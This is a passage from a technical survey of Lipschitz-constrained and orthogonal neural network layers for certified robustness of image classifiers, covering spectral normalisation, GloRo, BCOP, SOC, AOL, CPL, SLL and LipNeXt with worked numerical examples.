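Parseval training did no better than weight decay at any perturbation size. The attack was less effective against a network trained with the Lipschitz bound in its loss function, which kept 55.11% accuracy at size 0.5. The original gains from Parseval training on SVHN were also small, at about one point or less, which reduces the conflict between the two results. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe adding only the orthogonality penalty and do not mention convex combinations, so their network may correspond to the weaker of the two original versions. They also did not repeat the comparison on CIFAR-100, where Cisse and colleagues had found the largest gains.

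## Spectral normalisation and other ways to limit the largest singular value

Parseval training pulls every singular value towards one, although a layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on the largest. Other methods limit only the largest value, so a layer can learn to suppress directions that don't help distinguish the classes. However, a direction with a small singular value also adds little to the margin.

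### Dividing, clipping and setting all values to one

Suppose a dense layer's weight matrix has the singular values 4, 1 and 0.1. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by its spectral norm, 4, so the singular values become 1, 0.25 and 0.025. The layer then shrinks vectors along the second singular direction to a quarter of their length, and those along the third to a fortieth. Clipping lowers only the values above one, which gives 1, 1 and 0.1. Orthogonalisation sets all three to one.

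To compare the certificates, suppose the sign of the input's component along one of the three directions determines the class. The first layer maps this component to an output component z, and a last layer of norm one maps z to the scores z/√2 and −z/√2. The margin is then √2·|z|, so the certified radius is |z| divided by the spectral norm of the first layer. The table gives this radius for an input whose component is 1, so its true distance to the decision boundary is 1.

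| Treatment | Singular values | Radius, second direction | Radius, third direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4, 1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Divide by the norm | 1, 0.25, 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Clip at one | 1, 1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Set all to one | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing a layer's weights by their largest singular value does not by itself improve the certified radius, because it shrinks the margin by the same factor as the Lipschitz bound. It helps only if training continues under the constraint. The weights can then no longer raise the margin just by growing, so training has to raise the useful singular values relative to the largest. Otherwise, the components along the smaller singular directions shrink with every layer. If the second singular value is a quarter of the largest, then after ten normalised layers with the same singular directions, the second component would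 be about a millionth of its original size.

There are several ways to apply a limit during training, and they don't all use the same norm for convolutions.

| Method | What happens in training | Norm used for a convolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | The loss includes the squared norm of each layer | ‖K‖ |
| Division | Each layer uses its weights divided by their norm | ‖K‖ |
| Projection | A layer above a chosen limit is scaled down after each update | ‖J‖ |
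| Lipschitz-margin training | The loss demands a margin proportional to the bound L | ‖J‖ |
| GloRo | An extra "not certified" class has a score that depends on L | ‖J‖ |

### Penalising the norm

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) adds λ/2 times the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms to the classification loss. Let σ be a matrix's largest singular value, v the unit vector that the matrix stretches most, and u the direction of the resulting output. The penalty's gradient is λσuvᵀ, so a gradient step on it lowers only the largest singular value. With the paper's λ of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, one step would change singular values of 4, 1 and 0.1 to 3.996, 1 and 0.1. Weight decay of the same strength would shrink all three by 0.1%.

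They estimate σ, u and v with one power iteration per training step, starting from the previous step's vector. The printed algorithm sets u to Wv and then v to Wᵀu, and mistakenly estimates σ as ‖u‖/‖v‖, which converges to 1/σ. For the 1 × 1 matrix (4), starting from v = 1, it gives u = 4, v = 16 and an estimate of 1/4 instead of 4. The ratio should be ‖v‖/‖u‖, and both vectors have to be scaled to length one before they are used in the gradient.

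For a convolution, Yoshida and Miyato apply the penalty to the filter matrix K, so it does not control the layer's Lipschitz constant directly.

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, by Gouk, Frank and colleagues, also objects that the penalty adds the norms, whereas the Lipschitz bound multiplies them. This matters less than it may seem, because a small enough penalty does force a small product. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of d norms is at most the average of their squares, raised to the power d/2. The bigger problem is that nobody can predict how small the penalty will get, since each norm settles where the effects of the penalty and the classification loss balance.

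Yoshida and Miyato aimed to improve accuracy on new data, and they report no certified radii. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained in batches of 4,096 reached 88.5% test accuracy with the penalty, 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% with neither. In batches of 64, the penalty helped less, raising accuracy from 89.8% to 90.4%. In the previous section's SVHN experiment, the same kind of penalty gave about as much resistance to attack as weight decay.

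### Dividing by the norm at every step

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value to stabilise the training of image generators. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. If the discriminator's output changes too abruptly, the generator gets no useful gradient. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant reduces this problem.

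For each weight matrix W, the algorithm stores one unit vector u, which starts out random. Every training step then does the following:

1. Compute Wᵀu and scale it to length one. Call the result v.
2. Compute Wv and scale it to length one. Store the result as the new u.
3. Compute σ = uᵀWv, the estimate of the spectral norm.
4. Run the layer with W/σ in place of W.
5. Update W by a gradient step on the loss, including the effect of W on σ.

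Take W to be diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 0.1, and let u start with three equal entries. The first pass of power iteration gives σ = 3.887, so W/σ has norm 1.029. If W stays the same, the second pass gives σ = 3.9995 and a norm of 1.0001. Power iteration never overestimates ‖W‖, so the norm of W/σ is never below one, apart from rounding.

The gradient in step 5 has no component along W, because multiplying W by a constant leaves W/σ unchanged. Miyato and colleagues derive a formula for this gradient that subtracts a multiple of uvᵀ from the ordinary gradient. They interpret the subtracted term as a penalty on the direction that W stretches most, with a strength that adapts to the data, whereas Yoshida and Miyato use a fixed strength λ.

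During training on CIFAR-10, the measured norms of a discriminator's seven convolution layers mostly stayed within 0.05 of one, although those of the sixth and seventh layers differed from one by more than 0.1 at first. If all seven norms were 1.05, their product would be 1.41, so even for dense layers a certificate should use norms measured after training instead of assuming a Lipschitz constant of L = 1.

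In the image results, spectral normalisation did better than weight normalisation, but its lead over an orthonormality penalty like Parseval's was less clear. On CIFAR-10, the inception score, an automatic measure of image quality, was 7.42 with spectral normalisation, 7.40 with the orthonormality penalty and 6.84 with weight normalisation. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the orthonormality penalty scored 8.56 and spectral normalisation 8.28 after equal training. After twice as many updates, the two were nearly level, at 8.67 for the penalty and 8.69 for spectral normalisation.

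In another experiment, Miyato and colleagues widened the discriminator's layers, particularly the last convolution. The orthonormality penalty then worked less well, while spectral normalisation worked as well as before. They suggest that the penalty forced the wider layer to use directions it did not need. Tsuzuku and colleagues object to Parseval networks on the same grounds, saying that they cannot discard irrelevant features. But Miyato and colleagues did not measure robustness, and a better image score does not imply a larger certified radius.

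### Which matrix Miyato and colleagues divide by

Miyato and colleagues divide a convolution's kernel by ‖K‖. The experiments in their GAN paper treat the kernel as a matrix with one row per output channel and one column for each combination of input channel, height and width. Gouk and colleagues also write that the method uses the reshaped kernel. Leino and colleagues cite the paper among works that compute Lipschitz bounds for various types of layers, which could suggest that it bounds ‖J‖ instead.

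According to a footnote in their paper, the true norm depends on stride and padding, but the answer differs only by a predefined constant. This is correct if the constant is an upper limit on the ratio ‖J‖/‖K‖, but wrong if it is the ratio itself, because the ratio changes with the weights and dividing by a fixed number cannot correct for it exactly.

Their standard discriminator has four 3 × 3 layers with stride one and three 4 × 4 layers with stride two. A normalised filter can have a Jacobian norm of up to 3 in the 3 × 3 layers and up to 2 in the 4 × 4 layers. Normalising every filter and the final dense layer therefore guarantees only that the discriminator's Lipschitz constant is at most 3⁴ × 2³ = 648. Such rough control may be enough for GAN training, but a certificate that assumed L = 1 could be false.

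PyTorch follows the original paper. According to its documentation, `spectral_norm` reshapes any weight array with more than two dimensions into a matrix before power iteration. For an ordinary convolution, the code keeps the output channels as rows and flattens everything else, which gives K. By default, it runs one power iteration per forward pass in training mode and reuses the stored vectors in evaluation mode. The corresponding Keras layer also flattens the kernel.

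The following test shows which norm an installed version of PyTorch uses:

```
import torch
from torch.nn.utils.parametrizations import spectral_norm

conv = torch.nn.Conv2d(1, 1, 3, padding=1,
                       padding_mode="circular", bias=False)
torch.nn.init.ones_(conv.weight)
conv = spectral_norm(conv)
print(conv(torch.ones(1, 1, 8, 8)).mean())
```

The filter has nine weights of one, so ‖K‖ = 3 and ‖J‖ = 9. If the function divides by ‖K‖, each weight becomes 1/3 and the code prints 3. It would print 1 if the function divided by ‖J‖.

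To normalise the operation instead, steps 1 and 2 of the algorithm can use the transposed convolution and the convolution in place of the two matrix products. The stored vector then has the size of the layer's output. The rest of the algorithm stays the same because dividing the kernel by a number divides J by the same number.

### Projecting after each update

Gouk and colleagues take an ordinary gradient step and then check each layer's norm against a chosen limit λ. If the norm exceeds λ, they multiply the weights by λ divided by the norm; otherwise they leave the weights unchanged. Spectral normalisation always divides by the norm, so it also scales up matrices whose norm is below 1. For example, it would change singular values of 0.5 and 0.2 to 1 and 0.4, whereas Gouk and colleagues' method with λ = 1 would leave them as they are.

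They describe the scaled matrix as the closest one within the limit. This is true in the spectral norm, though other matrices may be equally close. For singular values of 4, 1 and 0.1 and a limit of 1, scaling and clipping both move the matrix by 3 in the spectral norm. In the Frobenius norm, clipping moves it by 3 and scaling by 3.09. Scaling takes less computation because it requires only the largest singular value, not a full decomposition.

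For convolutions, Gouk and colleagues run power iteration on the layer itself, which limits ‖J‖ up to the error of the estimate. They also project batch normalisation layers by scaling down γ when the largest channel factor exceeds the limit λ. In a plain chain of d layers that all meet this limit, the Lipschitz constant is at most λᵈ.

A small experiment by Gouk and colleagues shows how restrictive the limit can be. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to fit sin(x) + cos(19x)/5, hoping that the limit would suppress the fast second term. At some settings it did, but with λ = 1 the networks could not follow sin(x), although its slope never exceeds one. They suspect that the optimisation was at fault. Shrinkage may also have contributed, because a network can reach its bound only if the signal passes through the direction that each layer stretches most.

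They compared projection with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on image data. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network without batch normalisation reached 88.98% test accuracy with projection, 87.30% with the penalty and 88.39% with neither. A wide residual network reached 95.64% with projection and 95.58% with the penalty. They had expected the penalty to do worse because it uses ‖K‖, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since projection also differs in setting a limit where the penalty adds a term to the loss. The largest gains came from combining projection with batch normalisation, which raised a VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.17% to 70.19%. Like Yoshida and Miyato, they report ordinary accuracy but not certified radii.

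### Adding the required margin to the scores

A certificate depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so L need not be fixed in advance. Lipschitz-margin training (Tsuzuku et al., 2018) does not constrain the weights and instead makes the loss depend on that ratio. The user chooses a radius c. At each training step, the method computes L, adds √2·c·L to every score except that of the true class, and applies the usual cross-entropy loss. The true class still has the highest score only if its margin is large enough to certify the radius c.

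The scores 2.1, 0.7 and −0.3 from the first section, with L = 1 and the first class correct, have a certified radius of 0.99. For c = 0.5, the method adds 0.707 to each incorrect class's score, which gives 2.1, 1.407 and 0.407, so the correct class still leads. For c = 1, it adds 1.414, which gives 2.1, 2.114 and 1.114, so the second class leads and the cross-entropy loss is 0.87, up from 0.29 for the original scores. Training can reduce this loss by widening the margin, lowering L, or both. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but cannot tell classes apart.

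They compute L by power iteration on each whole layer, so for convolutions they use ‖J‖. Their version doesn't need a transposed convolution, because the gradient of ‖Ju‖²/2 with respect to u is JᵀJu, which automatic differentiation provides. One iteration per training step takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. The same procedure can measure a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one linear map. For a batch normalisation layer alone, they found that the stored vector could stay on one channel even after another channel's factor had become larger. They prevent this by adding a little noise to the vector at every step.

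For the final certificate, they give a formula that adds a safety allowance to the power-iteration estimate. The result from one random start has only about a 20% chance of being an upper bound. If the largest result from 128 starts is used, the chance that it is not an upper bound is below 10⁻¹², according to their proof. A full singular value decomposition avoids this risk.

On a small MNIST network (28 × 28 images of handwritten digits), the training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The smallest perturbations that an attack found against the ordinary network had a median size of 0.97. For the typical image, the new network was therefore provably robust to a perturbation larger than one known to fool the old network.

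The gain was much smaller in a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN, where the median certified radius exceeded 0.029 and clean accuracy was 96.38%, compared with 98.31% under weight decay. When Tsuzuku and colleagues replaced the strided 1 × 1 convolutions with average pooling followed by unstrided 1 × 1 convolutions, and set c = 0.1, the median certified radius rose above 0.08 but accuracy fell to 86%. The radius was still well below the usual 36/255 (about 0.141).

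### GloRo's "not certified" class

Leino and colleagues' method, GloRo (short for "globally robust"), leaves the original scores alone and adds one more class, written ⊥, which means "not certified". For a required radius ε, its score is the largest value, over all classes j other than the predicted one, of

F_j + √2·L·ε.

If the predicted class still has the highest score, no other class can score higher within the radius ε, so the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network outputs ⊥. In the example above, the score of ⊥ is 1.407 for ε = 0.5, so the network predicts the first class. For ε = 1 it is 2.114, which exceeds the first class's score of 2.1, so the network outputs ⊥.

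Leino and colleagues first bound each score's rate of change separately and add the two rates. They then replace this sum with a tighter bound on how fast the difference between the two scores can change. When the last layer is dense, this bound can be ‖w_y − w_j‖·L_h, as in the sharper certificate from the first section.

The new class ⊥ needs no special treatment in training, because it is never the correct label and the ordinary cross-entropy loss therefore penalises a high score for it. In the example with ε = 1, the loss is 0.86, almost the same as in Lipschitz-margin training. The two methods differ more when there are many classes. If a hundred classes, rather than one, had the score −0.3, the ordinary loss would be 2.33. GloRo would raise it only to 2.43, because it adds a single competitor, whereas Lipschitz-margin training would raise the scores of all the distant classes and give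 a loss of 3.67. Leino and colleagues object that the older method penalises the network for decision boundaries that are far from the input.

They obtained their best results with a two-part loss. The first part is the cross-entropy of the original scores, which rewards correct predictions. The second penalises how much adding ⊥ changes the predicted probabilities, which rewards certifiable predictions. A weight sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

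The extra class ⊥ also gives a guarantee about the whole input space. Suppose the network uses ε/2 in the formula, and two inputs at most ε apart both receive labels other than ⊥. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so the underlying classifier must give it both labels, and the two labels must therefore be the same. Any two regions with different labels are thus more than ε apart, separated by a band where the output is ⊥.

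Neither method forces L down to one. Once an image has more margin than its certificate requires, multiplying all the scores and L by the same factor lowers the loss without changing the certified radius. This may be why GloRo's CIFAR-10 network has a bound of 15.8. That is still far below the bound of about 12 million that ordinary training gave the same architecture.

Leino and colleagues compute the norms of convolution layers using the power method of Gouk and colleagues, which measures ‖J‖. They reuse the vectors between training steps, then run the method to convergence once before certifying. Other researchers later found faults in the GloRo code. The table shows the results reported in the 2021 GloRo paper, in per cent. The attack searched for a perturbation within the stated radius by taking repeated gradient steps.

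| Dataset and l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy | Best earlier deterministic method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| Tiny-Imagenet, 36/255 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 | 20.1 |

The true share of images that the model classifies correctly and robustly lies between the certified figure and the accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, these differ by 10.8 points. Leino and colleagues estimate that replacing the upper bound on L with the largest rate of change they could find would raise the certified figure from 58% to 64%. The 64% figure would not be a certificate, but it suggests that a loose bound accounts for about half the gap.

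Randomised smoothing, whose guarantee is only probabilistic, reached 64.2% on CIFAR-10. It took more than ten hours to certify the 10,000 test images, while GloRo took 0.4 seconds. GloRo's networks used MinMax, an activation function that sorts pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero as ReLU does. With ReLU, GloRo still matched or outperformed the earlier deterministic methods, but by a smaller margin.

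A bound that holds only near the input can be tighter than a global one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use such a local bound in the loss in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*. For each image, they find which ReLUs stay at zero throughout the allowed perturbations and remove the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices before computing the norms. For example, the norm of a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 falls from 4 to 1 if the ReLU after the first output stays at zero. They also cap the activations at learned thresholds to make more outputs constant.

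Huang and colleagues report a certified robust accuracy of 60.7% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 with a capped version of the same sorting activation, and 54.3% with ReLU. The first figure is 2.3 points higher than GloRo's, but their method runs power iterations for every image, whereas a global bound is computed only once, after training.

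## Layers built to have norm one

The methods in the previous section limit only a layer's largest singular value. The smaller ones can still shrink and reduce the margin, so a bound of one is useful only if the network comes close to it.

If a classifier separates two classes by the sign of a 1-Lipschitz score F, its certified radius at x is |F(x)|, which cannot exceed the distance from x to the decision boundary. If F changes at only a tenth of the maximum rate of one, the radius is at most a tenth of that distance. Brau and colleagues point out that the distance to the boundary changes at rate one almost everywhere. A smooth score whose gradient has length one around the boundary equals the signed distance near the boundary, with the sign indicating the class, so its certificate is exact there.

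### Gradient norm attenuation

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian. A layer of norm one can shorten the gradient but cannot lengthen it, so small losses in many layers leave the whole network with a slope far below one. In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse identified this problem, called gradient norm attenuation, and solved it for fully connected networks by making every layer preserve the gradient's length. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* extends the solution to convolutions.

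A linear layer whose Jacobian has orthonormal rows preserves the length of every gradient passed back through it. If the layer has as many outputs as inputs, it also preserves the length of every input. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to shorten some inputs, but it can still preserve the length of every gradient. This matters because the slope of the scores depends on the gradients.

Even when the weights are orthogonal, the activation function can shrink the gradient. ReLU multiplies each entry of the gradient by one where its input was positive and by zero elsewhere. If each layer sets a random half of the entries to zero, the squared length halves on average, and after ten layers the gradient has about 1/32 of its original length. Training can avoid this shrinkage by keeping nearly all the ReLUs active, but the network is then nearly linear.

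The function |x| illustrates the conflict. Suppose a network multiplies the number x by a vector w, adds biases, applies ReLU and takes the inner product with a vector v, where v and w each have norm at most one. Its slope is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the slope can be 1 only if v = w and −1 only if v = −w, so the network cannot represent |x|, which needs both slopes. With the form used earlier, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the closest it can get is |x|/2, which halves every certified radius.

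MinMax, the activation that sorts pairs of values, has no such loss. Near almost every input, it either leaves each pair alone or swaps it, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. A network with MinMax can compute |x| using only steps of norm one. It maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorts the pair to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and takes the inner product with (1, −1)/√2. Anil and colleagues proposed the more general GroupSort, which sorts groups of any size, and MinMax is the case with groups of two.

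Hu and colleagues show that sorting a pair of numbers is the same as rotating the pair, taking the absolute value of one coordinate, and rotating back. For example, rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−1.414, 2.828). Removing the minus sign and rotating back gives (3, 1). Their network, LipNeXt, therefore takes absolute values directly in a chosen share of the channels, three quarters by default, and leaves the other channels linear.

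### ReLU inside a residual layer

ReLU can also preserve gradients if a layer subtracts its output from the input. The function x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −x for positive x and x for negative x, so it computes −|x|, with a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The same idea works for vectors. With a single hidden unit, the layer

x − 2w·ReLU(wᵀx + b)/‖w‖²

leaves one side of the plane wᵀx + b = 0 unchanged and reflects the other side across it. This folds the input space like a sheet of paper, without stretching or shrinking it anywhere.

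Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set (a closed and bounded region) as closely as desired. The signed distance to a decision boundary is such a function, so for two classes, one of these networks could give certificates almost as large as the distance to any chosen boundary. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network. It also applies only to networks with a single output, whereas most classifiers output a score for each class.

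Unser and Ducotterd warn that limiting every layer's Lipschitz constant necessarily makes a network less expressive. This is compatible with the theorem, because a network with these limits can never represent a function that changes at a rate above one. The theorem shows only that, with suitable layers, the limits need not exclude functions that stay within that rate.

### When a convolution is orthogonal

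A convolution with circular padding and stride one multiplies each wave of frequency f in the input by a matrix H(f), the convolution's frequency response at f. The waves are orthogonal, so the convolution preserves length if and only if every H(f) does. If it has as many output channels as input channels, it is therefore orthogonal if and only if every H(f) is unitary. A unitary matrix is the complex counterpart of an orthogonal matrix, and multiplying it by its conjugate transpose gives the identity. Unser and Ducotterd call a frequency response with this property paraunitary. A 1-Lipschitz layer has to meet only the weaker condition that no H(f) has a norm above one.

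For a one-dimensional kernel of width two, the condition translates into simple equations for the weights. Let the matrix A hold the weights for the first position in the window and B those for the second, so K = [A B] and H(f) = A + zB, where z = e^(2πif/n). The product of H(f) and its conjugate transpose is

AAᵀ + BBᵀ + z·BAᵀ + z̄·ABᵀ,

where z̄ is the complex conjugate of z. The first two terms add up to KKᵀ. On a circle of at least three positions, the whole expression equals the identity at every frequency only if KKᵀ = I and ABᵀ = 0.

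If the rows of K are orthonormal, the first equation holds but the second may not. The rows of J for one output position are then orthonormal, but the windows of neighbouring positions overlap, so the inner products between their rows, which are the entries of ABᵀ, can be nonzero. For the filter (1, 1)/√2, KKᵀ is 1 and ABᵀ is 1/2, so the layer's norm is √2 instead of one. Wider kernels need one more equation for each additional shift at which two windows overlap.

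### BCOP composes small orthogonal blocks

Both equations hold if A = P and B = I − P, where P is the matrix that projects a vector of channel values onto some subspace. Since P is symmetric and P² = P, the product P(I − P) is zero, and P² + (I − P)² = P + (I − P) = I. The layer splits the channel vector at every position into two perpendicular parts, shifts one part by one position and adds the two together. If P projects onto the direction (1, 1)/√2, the result is the two-channel layer shown earlier, in which all eight weights are 1/2 or −1/2.

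Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP), the method proposed in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation*, builds larger kernels from such blocks. It starts with an orthogonal c × c matrix that mixes the channels, then appends k − 1 vertical and k − 1 horizontal blocks of width two, so a 3 × 3 kernel needs five matrices. BCOP obtains each projection by orthogonalising the columns of an unconstrained matrix to get R and setting P = RRᵀ. The five layers merge into a single 3 × 3 kernel, so the finished network runs ordinary convolutions.

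Compositions of this kind give every orthogonal kernel in one dimension but only some in two dimensions, and it was unclear whether a simple change to the method would give the rest.

A second limitation comes from the rank of P, the number of dimensions it projects onto. The rank is a whole number, so small training steps cannot change it. The orthogonal convolutions therefore form separate pieces, and gradient descent stays in the piece where it starts. In one dimension, with 64 channels and width three, there are 258 pieces. BCOP sets every rank to half the number of channels. With twice as many channels, a single piece contains a copy of every convolution that the composition could produce with any ranks, but the layer has four times as many parameters.

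### Cayley transforms and reflectors in the frequency domain

It is also possible to make each H(f) unitary separately. The Cayley transform turns a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, which mathematicians call skew-symmetric, into the orthogonal matrix

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Any square matrix θ of free parameters gives a suitable A = θ − θᵀ. For example:

```
A = [  0    0.5 ]        Q = [ 0.6  -0.8 ]
    [ -0.5  0   ]            [ 0.8   0.6 ]
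```

Since A² = −0.25·I, the product (I + A)(I − A) is 1.25·I, so the inverse of I + A is 0.8(I − A) and Q = 0.8(I − A)². Both columns of Q have squared length 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their inner product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Q maps (3, 4), which has length 5, to (−1.4, 4.8), which also has length 5 because 1.96 + 23.04 = 25.

For a convolution, Trockman and Kolter (2021) take the Fourier transform of the kernel, apply the complex version of this formula at every frequency, multiply by the transformed input and transform back. The layer is exactly orthogonal under circular padding, apart from rounding error. However, making each H(f) unitary separately generally gives a kernel as large as the image, so the layer keeps its weights in the frequency domain and transforms every input, even after training. Prach, Brau and colleagues estimate in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) that, for 64 channels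 and 32 × 32 positions, the weight transformation stores about 6.3 million numbers during training, compared with 36,864 weights in an ordinary 3 × 3 kernel with 64 channels.

Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) works the same way but replaces each frequency matrix V with V(V*V)^(−1/2), where V* is the conjugate transpose. This sets all the singular values of V to one and leaves its singular directions unchanged. LOT computes the inverse square root with ten steps of an iteration that updates two matrices, Y and Z. Prach and colleagues state that Y converges to the inverse square root, but in the iteration they print, Z does. For example, if V is the number 0.5, the inverse square root of V*V is 2, and Z tends to 2 while Y tends to 0.5.

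Block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid the iteration. They use

I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ,

which reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. If θ is the single column (1, 2), the formula gives

```
[  0.6  -0.8 ]
[ -0.8  -0.6 ]
```

which is again orthogonal. The matrix θ must have fewer columns than rows. Brau and colleagues list it as square, but for any invertible square θ the formula gives −I, whatever the parameters. The inverse is cheap if θ has few columns. A single reflector can represent only symmetric orthogonal matrices (in the frequency domain, their complex counterparts), so a rotation such as Q takes two of them.

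Hu and colleagues object to BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from these layers, because it uses arithmetic with complex numbers. Common software does not support this arithmetic at low precision, so BRONet cannot take full advantage of hardware that computes fastest with 16-bit numbers.

### SOC sums a series of convolutions

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is also orthogonal. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), which Singla and Feizi proposed in 2021, applies this fact to the whole Jacobian without building it. If L is a kernel whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric, the layer computes

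x + L⋆x + L⋆L⋆x/2 + L⋆L⋆L⋆x/6 + …,

where ⋆ is convolution. SOC first scales L so that its norm is about one, then cuts off the series after 5 terms in training and 12 in use.

The cut-off makes the layer only approximately orthogonal. If L has norm one, stopping at the fifth power can give the layer a norm of 1.0009. After 12 terms, the error is below 10⁻⁸. The main drawback is running time, because each further term requires another convolution for every input.

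*Orthogonium*, a PyTorch library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), computes the kernel of an SOC layer once after each weight update, although Brau and colleagues write that this kernel cannot be stored. The library convolves L with itself and adds up the resulting kernels, so a single convolution replaces the series. With 3 × 3 windows and five powers, the stored kernel is 11 × 11, so it has 121 weights per pair of channels, compared with 45 for five convolutions in sequence. The gain is therefore mainly in memory, because training no longer has to store the output of every term.

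Boissin and colleagues also note that the proof for SOC assumes circular padding while the original code pads with zeros, and they find it hard to determine how this affects the layer's norm. Zero padding makes no difference if every convolution in the series uses it, because the weights that connect position p to position q are still minus the transpose of those that connect q to p. The zero-padded Jacobian is therefore also skew-symmetric, and its exponential is orthogonal. If a stored kernel is instead applied once with zero padding, its Jacobian is a block of a larger orthogonal matrix, so the Jacobian's norm is at most one, but the output can have a smaller norm than the input because of losses at the edges.

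### AOL rescales by a bound

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, guarantee a norm of at most one without requiring exact orthogonality. For a weight matrix P, let G = PᵀP. AOL divides column i of P by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of G.

To see why this works, let dᵢ be the factor that multiplies column i, so that dᵢ² is one divided by the sum of |Gᵢⱼ| over j. For any vector v, the squared length of the output is at most the sum of |Gᵢⱼ|·dᵢ|vᵢ|·dⱼ|vⱼ| over all i and j. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², this is at most the sum of |Gᵢⱼ|·dᵢ²vᵢ² over all i and j. Summing over j first gives the sum of vᵢ², which is the squared length of v.

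The matrix P with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) gives G = PᵀP with rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). These rows sum to 6 and 4, so AOL divides the columns of P by √6 and 2. The resulting matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41. If the columns of P were perpendicular, G would be diagonal and both singular values would be one. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the columns nearly perpendicular.

Without the square root, the layer may not be 1-Lipschitz. Hu and colleagues omit it when they summarise AOL, and their formula turns the 1 × 1 matrix (0.5) into 0.5/0.25 = 2.

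For convolutions, AOL obtains the entries of JᵀJ by convolving the kernel with its transposed mirror image, and computes one factor for each input channel. With a single channel, this calculation is the first step of the zero-padding bound by Delattre and colleagues. That step gave a bound of 1.291 for the filter (1, 1, −1)/√3, so AOL divides the filter by 1.291. The guarantee holds for circular and zero padding and does not depend on the image size. *Orthogonium* repeats the calculation, as Gram iteration does, to get a tighter scaling.

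### CPL and SLL put the activation inside the layer

The convex potential layer (CPL) extends the folding layer above to many hidden units:

x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b).

The layer's Jacobian is I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖², where S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW/‖W‖² lie between 0 and 1, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1 and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. If the rows of W are perpendicular and equally long, the layer preserves the norm of every gradient passed back through it.

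CPL estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration, and an estimate that is too low can make the layer's norm larger than one. If the estimate is 1% too low, the factor 2/‖W‖² is about 2% too high, and the smallest eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian can be −1.04 instead of −1. Over twenty such layers, the Lipschitz bound would be 2.2 instead of 1. The final certificate therefore needs an upper bound on ‖W‖.

Araujo and colleagues derived the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) from semidefinite programming (SDP). It replaces the single factor 1/‖W‖² with one factor per hidden unit, computed as in AOL, with a learned positive weight for each unit. SLL needs no power iteration, and its guarantee is exact apart from rounding. CPL and SLL both subtract from the input, so they must return as many channels as they receive, and both use two convolutions per layer.

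AOL, CPL and SLL can all shorten gradients, but Prach and colleagues looked for attenuation in their experiments and found no evidence of it. A possible explanation, from Hu and colleagues, is that these layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, even though they may start far from it. Exact orthogonality may therefore matter less than whether training can reach it.

### LipNeXt replaces learned spatial filters with shifts

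LipNeXt mixes channels and moves values between positions in separate steps. Each block multiplies the channel vector at every position by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the resulting channels by one position, and multiplies by Rᵀ. It then multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix M, adds a bias and applies the partial absolute value. Each step preserves the length of the gradient.

By default, a sixteenth of the channels shift in each of the four directions and the rest stay in place. Without the shifts, the network cannot combine information from different positions until its final pooling, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%. The shifts are circular, in line with the theorem discussed earlier, so each block adds a learned number at every position to help the network distinguish positions. These numbers are constant with respect to the input, so adding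 them does not affect the Lipschitz constant.

The final pooling takes the l2 norm of each channel over all positions instead of its average. The gradient of a vector's length has length one, so this step also preserves gradient length. Averaging over 32 × 32 positions would shrink it to 1/32 of its original value.

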